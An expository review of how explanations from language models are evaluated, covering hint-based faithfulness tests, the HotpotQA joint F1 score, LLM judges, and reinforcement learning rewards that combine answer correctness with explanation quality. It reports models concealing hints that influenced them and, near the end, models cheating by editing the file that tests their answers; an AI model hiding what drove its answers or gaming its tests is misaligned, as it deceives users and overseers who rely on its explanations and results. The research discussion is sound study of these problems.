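If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decides. But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

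Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), however, found in an earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS*, that no type of explanation they tested improved predictions on average. They used much smaller models, and their observer had the answers to ten similar questions even when given no explanations, which left less for the explanations to add.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that simulatability also has a weakness, because observers may rely on what they know about the world instead of on the explanation. Mayne and colleagues remove much of this effect by subtracting observers' accuracy without an explanation. The 2024 paper also cites a study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the models' behaviour.

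### How often models leave out what influenced them

Most estimates of how often explanations are unfaithful come from experiments with hints. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then repeats the question with a hint such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges this.

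The best-known test of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), it used six types of hint, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. Models acknowledged hints from an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

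The higher figures do not show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Scores also depend on the judging method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models when Claude Sonnet 4 judged its reasoning (68.3%), but first when Young used keyword matching backed by a panel of three other models (98.9%).

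Models acknowledge hints much less often in the final answer than in their reasoning, and the final answer is often the only explanation a user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword search to look for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where it had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. A benchmark that rates only the explanation in the final answer will therefore miss far more omissions than one that rates the reasoning trace.

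These rates do not directly measure how many *right* answers come with unfaithful explanations. Young's hints always pointed to a wrong option, so a product score would have given nearly all the affected answers zero anyway. A test that Young cites is more relevant. In it, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, omissions are most common where a product score gives credit, but the test covered only one model and one type of puzzle.

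Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test as a whole. They argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint can still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately, which makes it incomplete but not unfaithful. In their experiments with small models, at least 80% of explanations failed the test in every setting. But when they replaced the reasoning in these failed cases with three dots, the answer often changed (in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint), so the reasoning had influenced the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

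When one model was given the professor hint and explained its answer to the same question 16 times, it had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once. Extra attempts made little difference with two less conspicuous kinds of hint.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of an explanation false. But their results on repeated attempts are little reassurance to a user who sees only one explanation. A model that mentioned the hint in one out of eight explanations would have an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but seven out of eight users would still not be told about it.

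### When a sound justification is enough

One could argue that how a system reached its answer doesn't matter if the justification is sound. A mathematical proof is valid whether its author found it by careful deduction or a lucky guess, and nobody marks it down for leaving out the guess. Likewise, the explanation in output A supports its answer equally well for both systems.

This reply holds when the reader wants to know whether an answer is right and can check the whole argument. Anyone can look up where Ghanzi is and how large the Kalahari is, and if both facts are correct, the answer follows. The reply also holds for teaching, because a student who wants to learn how to add 36 and 59 will learn more from the schoolbook method than from an account of what happened inside Claude. For these purposes, the reasoning system and the memorising system should get identical scores, as long as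 the raters check the argument.

The reply is weaker when an explanation supports an answer without proving it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation can help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, but it may also lead the doctor to trust the model too much, and it can hide systematic errors. Textbook reasoning that fits one diagnosis often fits others too, so the doctor partly relies on the model having weighed the patient's symptoms, which it did not do.

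To predict or correct a system's behaviour, people need to know what caused it, and a sound justification may not identify the cause. An engineer who wants to fix Gemma's mistake about randomNum needs to know that the parameter names caused it. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know what actually decided the case, not respectable reasons that would have justified the same decision.

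Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Many people would accept the principle, so a rater who saw only the first answer could reasonably have given its explanation full marks.

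## How a product score compared with people's judgements on the HotpotQA leaderboard

HotpotQA has one of the longest records of ranking systems by a product-based score. Its leaderboard for questions with ten supplied paragraphs opened in October 2018 with a joint F1 of 40.16. The top system scored 77.54 in August 2023 and was still the newest entry in June 2024. The results below are therefore old and concern systems much smaller than today's language models. They are useful because researchers also had people use and rate the systems.

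On the version of the leaderboard where systems search all of Wikipedia, one entry has an answer F1 of 70.96 but a supporting-fact F1 of 0, so its joint F1 is 0. It ranks just below a system with an answer F1 of 12.14 and a joint F1 of 1.11.

### The charge of a false incentive

Schuff, Adel and Vu argued in *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) that ranking systems by joint F1 "creates a false incentive" that could hold back usable systems. Nobody had shown that joint F1 was related to how well people could use a system, and it penalises good explanations of wrong answers.

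Joint F1 also rewards poor explanations of right answers. In the paper's example, a system answers the Ghanzi question correctly and lists two sentences as its explanation. One places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, and the other gives the size of Ghanzi, which is irrelevant. The system leaves out the sentence that gives the area of the Kalahari, so the reader cannot check the answer. Precision and recall for the facts are both 1/2 and the answer is perfect, so joint F1 is 0.5.

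The supporting-fact F1 already gives this explanation half marks, because it only counts sentences and gives the one that contains the answer no more weight than any other. When the answer is exactly right, joint F1 equals the supporting-fact F1, so multiplication did not cause this problem.

### Two scores for coupling

Schuff, Adel and Vu proposed two scores for whether an explanation fits the answer given. Neither needs a reference answer or reference facts.

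**FARM**, the fact-removal score, deletes sentences from the source text and runs the system again:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

Here c_rel(k) is the share of a system's answers that change after deleting up to k sentences it listed as its explanation, and c_irr(k) is the share that change after deleting up to k sentences it did not list. The baseline system changed 77.06% of its answers when up to four listed sentences were deleted and 16.39% when up to four unlisted sentences were deleted, so FARM(4) is 0.7706 / (1 + 0.1639) = 0.662.

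**LocA**, the answer-location score, checks where the answer appears:

LocA = I / (A + O)

A is the number of answers, I is the number inside the listed sentences, and O is the number outside them. For the baseline, I was 67.48% of A and O was 11.55%, which gives 0.6748 / 1.1155 = 0.605.

FARM can distinguish the reasoning system from the memorising system, because a system that recalls its answer from training will often repeat it after the evidence is removed. LocA depends only on the output, so it can't make this distinction. It is also easy to game. A system that lists every sentence it received will almost always include the one with the answer, and LocA has no penalty for including the others.

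### Forty people and three models

Schuff, Adel and Vu then tested whether these scores or joint F1 better predicted how people would do at judging answers. They showed 40 people answers and explanations for 25 questions and asked whether each answer was correct. Each person saw either one model's output or the reference answers and facts.

The baseline was an existing model by Qi and colleagues. The second model, "Select and Forget", first chooses its supporting facts and then answers using only those. The third model keeps the baseline's design, but its training adds a penalty for mismatched answers and explanations. The penalty is heaviest for a right answer with the wrong facts.

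| Model | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA | Correct judgements by users, compared with baseline | Wrong answers accepted, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.51 | 66.20 | 60.49 | – | – |
| Select and Forget | 50.71 | 75.54 | 70.60 | +9.17% | −9.25% |
| Mismatch penalty | 49.66 | 73.32 | 67.92 | +10.79% | −6.43% |

The baseline had the highest joint F1, yet people judged its answers less accurately than those of the other two models and accepted more of its mistakes. A developer who chose a model by joint F1 would have picked the worst of the three for users. A developer who used either FARM(4) or LocA would have picked Select and Forget, the model for which people accepted the fewest wrong answers.

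This result is a good counterexample to the assumption that a higher joint F1 means a more useful system, but it is weak evidence about how the scores relate in general, because the study tested only three models with about ten people each. Schuff, Adel and Vu report a correlation of −0.97 between joint F1 and correct judgements, but with only three data points, its p-value is about 0.16. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a score unrelated to users' correct judgements would still give the same ranking as those judgements one time in six.

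The model with the mismatch penalty answered about as well as the baseline (answer F1 of 63.56 against 63.76). It scored lower on joint F1 because it listed more sentences, which raised recall on supporting facts from 85.26 to 93.26 but lowered precision from 78.01 to 66.79. The joint score differed from people's judgements because F1 treats an extra sentence and a missing one as similar faults. For someone checking an answer, a missing sentence can make the task impossible, while an extra one usually just takes time to read.

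### Fifteen systems and 75 people

Schuff and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study with ten systems submitted to the leaderboard and five artificial ones. They built the artificial systems from the reference annotations, some with random answers or facts. Five crowdworkers were assigned to each system, 75 in total, and each rated 25 questions.

After each question, people rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct ("utility") and whether it helped them understand how the model reached that answer ("consistency"). At the end, they filled in a four-question usability questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, about the whole system.

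Schuff and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings using Kendall's τ, which is based on whether two measures put each pair of items in the same order. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means that the two measures agree on three pairs out of four. Joint F1 correlated moderately with consistency, but most correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5.

The picture is more mixed if we compare the published averages for the nine submitted systems that the leaderboard ranks. They form 36 pairs.

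| Human rating | Pairs that joint F1 orders the same way | Pairs that it orders the opposite way | Pairs with tied ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| Consistency | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| Utility | 10 | 16 | 10 |

Joint F1 predicted fairly well which systems people found usable, but not which systems' explanations helped them check an answer. Utility ratings for the nine systems ranged only from 5.6 to 6.3, so the third row may be mostly noise.

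Only five people rated each system, which is very few. Seven submitted systems got higher usability ratings than the reference answers and facts, although all seven made mistakes and the reference by definition made none. Perhaps people disliked the reference facts, but chance is a simpler explanation.

Some of the other figures also look wrong. Schuff and colleagues use S2G-large to show that rankings contradict one another, because it came third on usability but last among the submitted systems on LocA, with 0.12. But the leaderboard shows that S2G-large got both the answer and the full set of facts exactly right on 45.8% of questions. Reference answers nearly always appear in the reference facts, so its LocA should be at least about 0.30. A text-matching error, perhaps over capital letters or punctuation, probably caused the low score. FE2H on ALBERT came first among the submitted systems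 in all five rankings that Schuff and colleagues compared, including the one by usability.

### Whether multiplication was at fault

The artificial systems are the best test of multiplying the scores, because some are perfect on one measure and very poor on the other. The table also shows the plain average of answer F1 and supporting-fact F1 for comparison.

| Answers and facts | Joint F1 | Average of the two F1 scores | Usability | Utility | Consistency | Seconds per question |
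|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers, reference facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 41 |
| Reference answers, every sentence supplied | 0.12 | 0.56 | 85.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 75 |
| Reference answers, random facts | 0.00 | 0.50 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Random answers, reference facts | 0.02 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 44 |
| Random answers, random facts | 0.00 | 0.01 | 23.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 49 |

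The second row shows the most striking failure of joint F1. This system listed about 41 sentences per question, so it scored 0.12, but people found it as usable as the reference. Its 2.5-point lead on usability means nothing, since it amounts to three steps on the rating scale across all five people's answers. People did notice the extra text, taking almost twice as long and rating the explanations lower. Some penalty was therefore fair, but not one that put the system below every submitted system. The overlap measure is again at fault, because the answers were perfect and joint F1 therefore equalled the F1 for the facts.

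The next two rows support multiplication. Perfect answers with irrelevant facts scored 15.8 on usability, and random answers with perfect facts scored 20.8. Both are about as low as the rating for a system that got everything wrong. Averaging the answer and explanation scores would have given them half marks. The product assumes that a good answer can't make up for a useless explanation, or a good explanation for a useless answer, and this was true for these users.

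The fourth row also suggests that an explanation of a wrong answer can be useful. People gave the reference facts 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide if the answer was correct, even though nearly all the answers were wrong. The facts revealed the mistakes, much as C does in the Ghanzi example. The near-zero product score was about right for the system as a whole, but it greatly understated how useful the explanations were.

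Joint F1, the average of the two F1 scores and answer F1 alone all put the nine ranked submissions in the same order. The three models in the earlier study also keep their order if an average replaces joint F1. Any disagreement between these rankings and people's judgements must therefore come from what F1 measures, not from multiplying the scores.

Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together. It put all the explanation-related human ratings in one group, and joint F1 and the supporting-fact scores in another. They conclude that joint F1 does not track any human rating.

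Like joint F1, joint precision and joint recall are products, but they were in the same group as the human ratings, whereas precision and recall for the facts alone were not. If anything, multiplying by the answer score brought these measures closer to the human ratings. The evidence for putting joint F1 in a separate group is also weak. Its link to that group was 0.55, about the same as joint precision's link to the human group (0.53). The published table gives only the main link for each measure, so it doesn't show how strongly joint F1 was linked to the human group. Only four of the 14 methods for choosing the number of groups supported the number used.

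### Whether the score wore out

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect by calculating the correlation between joint F1 and human ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, then moving the window forward. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low and in some cases negative. The researchers think developers had learned to raise joint F1 in ways that did not help users. They suspect that using several scores would have slowed the decline, and propose ranking systems by Pareto fronts instead of a single number.

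The pattern fits Goodhart's law, but the evidence for it is weak. The leaderboard's dates place at most five of the ten submitted systems in any 12-month period, and two in the last one. One unusual system or a few harsh raters could change the sign of the correlation.

The six systems from 2020 to 2022 had an average usability rating of 88.2, compared with 80.8 for the four from 2019. As systems improve, many of them also end up with similar scores, and random variation in the ratings is then enough to weaken a correlation even if nobody has gamed the metric. Showing that optimisation caused the decline in correlation would require finding systems that gained joint F1 through changes that users did not value.

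### Automatic measures for free text

For free-text explanations, the fault in e_i is at least as large. In *e-ViL*, the best automatic measure, BERTScore, had a rank correlation of only 0.293 with human ratings over all 3,566 explanations, and the results varied a lot between datasets:

- On VQA-X, where many explanations are short and predictable, the best measure reached 0.438.
- On e-SNLI-VE, the best reached 0.208.
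- On VCR, where explanations often speculate about people's motives, the best reached 0.138, and several measures had no significant correlation at all.

The measures are therefore weakest where explanations need the most reasoning. Disagreement between the human raters accounts for part of the shortfall, but probably not most of it. In a study that Schuff and colleagues cite, the best of 11 automatic measures correlated with human ratings at 0.39, while two different human ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.82.

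A weak correlation on single explanations matters less when comparing whole systems, because averaging over hundreds of questions reduces random errors. It does not reduce systematic errors, so if a measure gives higher scores to explanations that use the reference's wording, a system that writes that way will have an advantage however many questions there are.

### LLM judges as a replacement

LLM judges could replace text overlap, but results from 2026 range from good to poor. In *XAI-Arena*, GPT-5.4 rated explanations of predictions made from tables of data, such as whether a tumour is benign. Its ratings correlated with those of participants in a 48-person study at 0.693.

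The judge did much worse on faithfulness. One technical test of faithfulness deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important and measures how much the prediction changes. The judge's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.127 with this test, so they tended to be slightly lower for explanations that were more faithful by this measure. The prompt also named the method that produced each explanation, and differences between methods accounted for about 87% of the variation in the judge's faithfulness ratings, so the judge may largely have been rating the methods' reputations.

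Judges do better on a narrow question with a checkable answer. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM judge read 250 rationales without seeing the image and said which answer each one led to. They agreed 83.3% of the time, and the judge's choice matched the model's own answer 94.3% of the time. This tests the coupling between rationale and answer, so a judge can do for free text roughly what LocA does for supporting facts. A rationale that only states the answer would also pass, so the test doesn't measure explanation quality.

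Legal reasoning has been harder for LLM judges to score. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another much more (0.41) than the people did (0.09), on a scale where 0 is chance. The paper concludes that the judges share their own scoring pattern and that their consistency is not a sign of accuracy. This is a fair reason not to treat agreement between models as validation. But when people agree so little, their average is also a noisy standard, and even a perfect judge could not match it closely.

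Small samples are a problem in much of this work. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement between LLM judges and one legal expert, but it compared them on only 30 documents, and the margins of error were too wide for the result to be reliable. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, the highest correlations between judges and users were about 0.5, with p-values just under 0.1, which implies about a dozen data points. With so few, the lack of a significant result is not evidence that the judges were poor.

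Netflix has done the most thorough checking. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short explanations of why a viewer might like a film or series. Netflix tuned one judge for each of three criteria on about 900 explanations with human labels. It also used people's reasons for rejecting an explanation, so that a judge would learn to reject it for the right reason.

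The system rewrites a rejected explanation up to three times and drops it if it still fails. This makes the judges' verdicts a target, so they can become less reliable as a measure of quality (Goodhart's law). To guard against this and changes in the catalogue, at least three people rate a new sample of about 300 explanations every week, including some that passed only after rewriting. A judge triggers an alert if its agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below that of the average human rater.

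No judge triggered an alert during a five-week trial. The standard is lenient because it loosens whenever the raters disagree with one another, and Kong and colleagues do not publish the judges' rates of agreement. Five weeks is also short compared with the years over which joint F1 may have lost its value. In the weekly reviews, people still found problems that the agreement figures could miss, including explanations that met all three criteria but were confusing.

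## What happens when the product becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from checkable answers trains a model on questions whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics problems with a known result. The model writes several responses to each question, the program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. Under an outcome-only reward, a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, regardless of the reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even this check can fail when a model solves a problem correctly but writes the answer in a format the program does not recognise.

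A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If each response earns c_i × e_i, the average reward over the training questions is the product score, so maximising one maximises the other, with e_i measured by whatever proxy the training uses. GRPO does this only approximately, because it divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives some questions more weight than others.

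In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) also write the expected value of such a reward as the product of two factors. But they average quality over all outputs instead of only the correct ones, so their formula is not exact in general.

### Three rewards for the same four outputs

Suppose the four Ghanzi outputs are one group of responses, with the same explanation ratings as before (1 for A, 1/3 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D). The table gives each output's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

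| Output | Outcome-only: c | Product: c × e | Sum: c + e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, good explanation | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.63) | 2 (+1.27) |
| B: right, poor explanation | 1 (+1.00) | 0.33 (0.00) | 1.33 (+0.35) |
| C: wrong, explanation exposes the mistake | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−1.50) |
| D: wrong, persuasive explanation | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.82) | 1 (−0.12) |

The outcome-only reward encourages A and B equally, while the product encourages only A. If the group contained two more outputs like A, B's advantage under the product would be negative, and training would discourage B because of its explanation even though its answer is right.

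The sum discourages C the most and barely discourages D. It would do worse on a harder question where the model produced three outputs like C and one like D. The sum would then give D an advantage of +1.73, so training would teach the model to write persuasive wrong answers. The product would give all four outputs zero.

Several methods use a correctness gate to prevent this. *ReCode* (2025) rewards reasoning only if the model's code passes its tests, because the model could otherwise learn to exploit the neural network that scores the reasoning. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) gates its rewards for reasoning and visual grounding so that noise in them does not pull the model away from right answers. AdaGuard's reward goes further and penalises a wrong verdict more if the model reasoned first.

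### Questions the model never or always gets right

If every response in a group is wrong, a correctness gate gives all of them zero. Because the rewards are identical, GRPO sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard questions. For example, a model that solves a question one time in 100 will get all eight responses wrong in about 92% of groups of eight. An outcome-only reward has the same problem, but a gate also blocks credit for promising reasoning, which would have helped the model learn.

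Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, derive the variance of a gated reward within a group:

variance = p × v + p × (1 − p) × m²

Here p is the share of right answers, and m and v are the mean and variance of explanation quality among them. If p is 0, the reward's variance is 0. If p is 1, the reward's variance is v, whereas an outcome-only reward has no variance because every response earns 1. Multiplying by explanation quality therefore lets the model keep learning from questions it always gets right, but doesn't help it learn from questions it never gets right.

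The extra signal on easy questions can be mostly noise. Suppose all eight answers are right, and a judge gives four explanations 0.80 and the other four 0.82. The standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training pushes just as hard as it would if four answers were right and four wrong, even though the judge might well reverse the two scores if asked again.

Liu and colleagues reward partial progress on hard questions in a first stage of training. If fewer than half of the model's eight answers to a question are right, the model gets the question again with a series of sub-questions leading up to it. A program checks each sub-answer, which counts only if it and all the earlier ones are right. Half the reward is proportional to the share of sub-answers that count. The model gets the other half only if every sub-answer and the main answer are right. With four sub-questions,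 a model that gets the first two right and the third wrong receives 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25.

This stage raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four science and mathematics benchmarks to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% under outcome-only training. It also rewards responses with wrong final answers, but only for steps that a program has checked, so a persuasive style does not increase the reward.

### Accuracy rises while consistency falls

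Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. An LLM judge checked whether the reasoning supported the final answer. In one inconsistent response, the reasoning ended with X = −11, but the model answered 10, which was correct and would have earned full reward.

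Outcome-only training raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of questions with both a right answer and consistent reasoning hardly changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. That share is a product score with an all-or-nothing explanation term. Dividing it by accuracy gives the share of right answers that had consistent reasoning, which fell from about 97% to 88%. This drop roughly offset the gain in accuracy, so neither change is visible in the product.

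During training, however, the product peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. A developer would have noticed this decline by plotting the product during training, but not by comparing only the first and last versions.

The judge sometimes flagged consistent responses by mistake, for example when the options appeared only in the image, which it did not have access to. These errors could affect the model both before and after training, so they probably do not explain the whole change.

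In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger decline in chess. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 worked examples that analyse several candidate moves, estimate the chance of winning after each, and choose one. They measured accuracy as how often the model picks the best move, and consistency as how often it picks the move it rated most likely to win.

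The last column below multiplies the two published figures as an illustration. The study does not report this product. Its consistency figure covers wrong moves as well as right ones, so the result differs somewhat from an *e-ViL* product score.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | Consistency | Accuracy × consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before reinforcement learning | 0.212 | 0.961 | 0.204 |
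| Qwen3-8B, outcome-only | 0.534 | 0.721 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-8B, sum with checked claims | 0.536 | 0.978 | 0.524 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before reinforcement learning | 0.215 | 0.978 | 0.210 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, outcome-only | 0.541 | 0.312 | 0.169 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, sum with checked claims | 0.545 | 0.985 | 0.537 |

Outcome-only training nearly doubled the product for Qwen3-8B, even though the model contradicted its own analysis in 28% of positions, up from 4%, and its estimates of the chance of winning became less accurate. Task accuracy had risen by a factor of 2.5, so the product would have fallen only if consistency had dropped below about 0.38. The other model's consistency did drop that far, and its product fell.

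Outcome-only training does not always have this effect. When Jia and colleagues used the same training framework with GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, accuracy on the five image benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and the share of right answers that were consistent also rose slightly. Kim, Wang and colleagues also trained a model on GSM8K, but its consistency fell from 0.821 to 0.621. Since both studies used GSM8K, the choice of training questions cannot fully explain the different results. The studies also used different models and tests.

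*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) supports a more optimistic view of outcome-only rewards. It finds that training with them improves a measure that counts a response as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. But a joint measure can rise because of accuracy alone, as it did for Qwen3-8B in chess. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the more cautious conclusion stated in its title.

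### Rewards that kept both high

Jia and colleagues compared several ways to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | Accuracy | Right and consistent | Consistent share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 53.6 | 47.4 | 88 |
| Sum with the average score of the steps | 49.1 | 46.8 | 95 |
| Sum with an LLM judge's score | 53.8 | 52.3 | 97 |
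| Ranking of right answers | 55.9 | 54.7 | 98 |

Their ranking reward did best. An LLM judge ranks only the responses that answer a question correctly, and can declare ties. Each response's score is the fraction of the other ranked responses it beats, counting a tie as half, minus the group's average. If one response ranks first, two tie for second and one ranks last, their scores are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Each also gets 1 for its correct answer, making the rewards 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Responses with wrong answers get 0.

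A right answer therefore always earns at least 0.5, however poor its explanation, whereas under a product it can earn zero. This scheme is close to a lexicographic rule, which would compare explanations only between equally correct answers. Ties also reduce noise on easy questions, because if the judge ranks all the right answers equal, they earn the same reward.

Unlike the sum with a judge's score, the ranking reward compares responses side by side and ignores wrong answers, so the comparison does not show which feature mattered more. The sum also kept consistency high, so rewarding the reasoning behind wrong answers did no obvious harm. But the table does not show whether the wrong answers became more persuasive.

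Kim, Wang and colleagues also used a sum, which kept both accuracy and consistency high. They rewarded the model separately for its format, its move and the claims in its reasoning. Fine-tuning examples had taught it to write those claims in a fixed form, so a program could find them and check them against the rules of chess and a chess engine's calculations.

Adding the two scores is much less risky if the explanation's facts are checked. In the Ghanzi example, C would earn more than D because D contains a false statement. But checking facts alone would give B's irrelevant statement full marks, because it is true. The chess format avoids this by specifying which claims the model has to make. *VeriLogic* (2026) similarly rewards reasoning separately from the final answer in logic problems, using machine-checked proofs, but it does not verify every step written in ordinary language.

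Some of the improvement in chess is on measures that were directly rewarded, such as the accuracy of the estimated chances of winning. In a separate test, three LLM judges rated the reasoning of Qwen3-8B at 3.42 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for an equally accurate model trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only model had never seen the worked examples, so the clearer format may account for part of the gap.

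In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), the closest test of a literal product, Wang, Liu and colleagues trained models to compare two responses to a request, list reasons and choose the better response. The reward is the score for the choice (1 if correct, 0 if not) multiplied by a score for how well the reasons match those given by human experts. Matching reasons earn more if they come early in the list. If the experts gave two reasons and the model's first and third match them, the reasons score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If its second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58.

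Outcome-only training lowered the share of human reasons that the model recovered, from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on the product raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which was not the main focus of training, the product raised the share only from 0.24 to 0.25, but outcome-only training lowered it to 0.17. The product also improved the models' choices. For the smaller of two models, the average score on two benchmarks was 82.9 with the product and 76.8 without it. For the larger, it was 84.6 with the product and 80.3 without it.

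The researchers also looked for reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other. These made up 18% of reasons before training, 62% after outcome-only training and 0.05% after training with the product. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model's choices stopped matching its own reasoning, so the outcome reward was also necessary. But they did not test adding the two rewards, so the results support using both without showing that multiplication is the best way to combine them.

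### Bounded multiplication in SCOPE-RL

After the stage with sub-questions, SCOPE-RL has a second stage that improves the reasoning behind right answers. Wrong answers earn 0. For a right answer, an LLM judge divides the reasoning into steps and labels each as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal of correct reasoning, or an error. The reward is then:

reward = share of useful steps × penalties × length factor

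Each penalty is 1 − (w × s), where s is the share of steps with that label and w is the label's weight. The weights are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversals and 0.40 for errors. The length factor is 1 / (1 + 0.5 × ln(N + 1)), where N is the number of steps.

Suppose a right answer has ten steps, of which six are useful, two mechanical, one redundant and one an error. The penalties multiply to 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.931, and the length factor is 0.455. The reward is 0.6 × 0.931 × 0.455 = 0.254.

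Liu and colleagues reject a plain sum, because a short response could make up for poor reasoning, and a plain product, because one bad category could reduce the whole reward to zero. They instead bound each penalty, so even if every step were an error, the error penalty would only multiply the reward by 0.6.

The bound does not cover the share of useful steps, however, so a right answer with no useful steps still earns zero, the same as a wrong one. The length factor is also stronger than it looks. Ten useful steps earn 0.455 and a single one earns 0.743, so the reward favours leaving out as many steps as possible while still getting the answer right.

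The second stage shortened responses by 16%, while accuracy stayed about the same (65.9% after the first stage and 66.4% after the second). In 200 comparisons where both models answered correctly, three experts preferred SCOPE-RL's reasoning to the outcome-only model's 70.5% of the time.

Removing parts of the second-stage reward had these effects:

| Second-stage reward | Average accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per response |
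|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| Without the share of useful steps | 58.81% | 58.84% | 4,281 |
| Without the penalties | 60.86% | 61.00% | 5,328 |
| Without the length factor | 63.33% | 62.37% | 7,882 |
| One overall judge score instead of step labels | 63.98% | 64.14% | 7,277 |

All four reduced versions ended up less accurate than the model was before the second stage. A correctness gate stops wrong answers from earning reward, but it does not guarantee that accuracy will not fall while the model learns to improve its reasoning. None of the versions replaced the bounded multiplication with a plain sum or product, so the experiment does not test the reasons for rejecting those alternatives.

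### Direct comparisons of sums and products

Damani and colleagues compared multiplying accuracy and quality scores with adding them, although their quality score measures how human-like an output is rather than how well it explains an answer. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a person wrote the output. The output also scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The reward is either the product or the sum of this score and the probability.

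Using the product instead of the sum made little difference when the model fixed bugs in code, but it mattered a lot on an arithmetic task in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answers. The sum still rewarded cheating. Models trained with the product cheated 1% of the time, compared with more than 96% for models trained on the test result without the discriminator.

Suppose the discriminator always recognises cheating and gives it 0, but gives honest attempts 0.5, and the model's honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Under the sum, cheating scores 1 + 0 = 1 and an honest attempt scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average. Under the product, cheating scores 1 × 0 = 0 and an honest attempt scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average.

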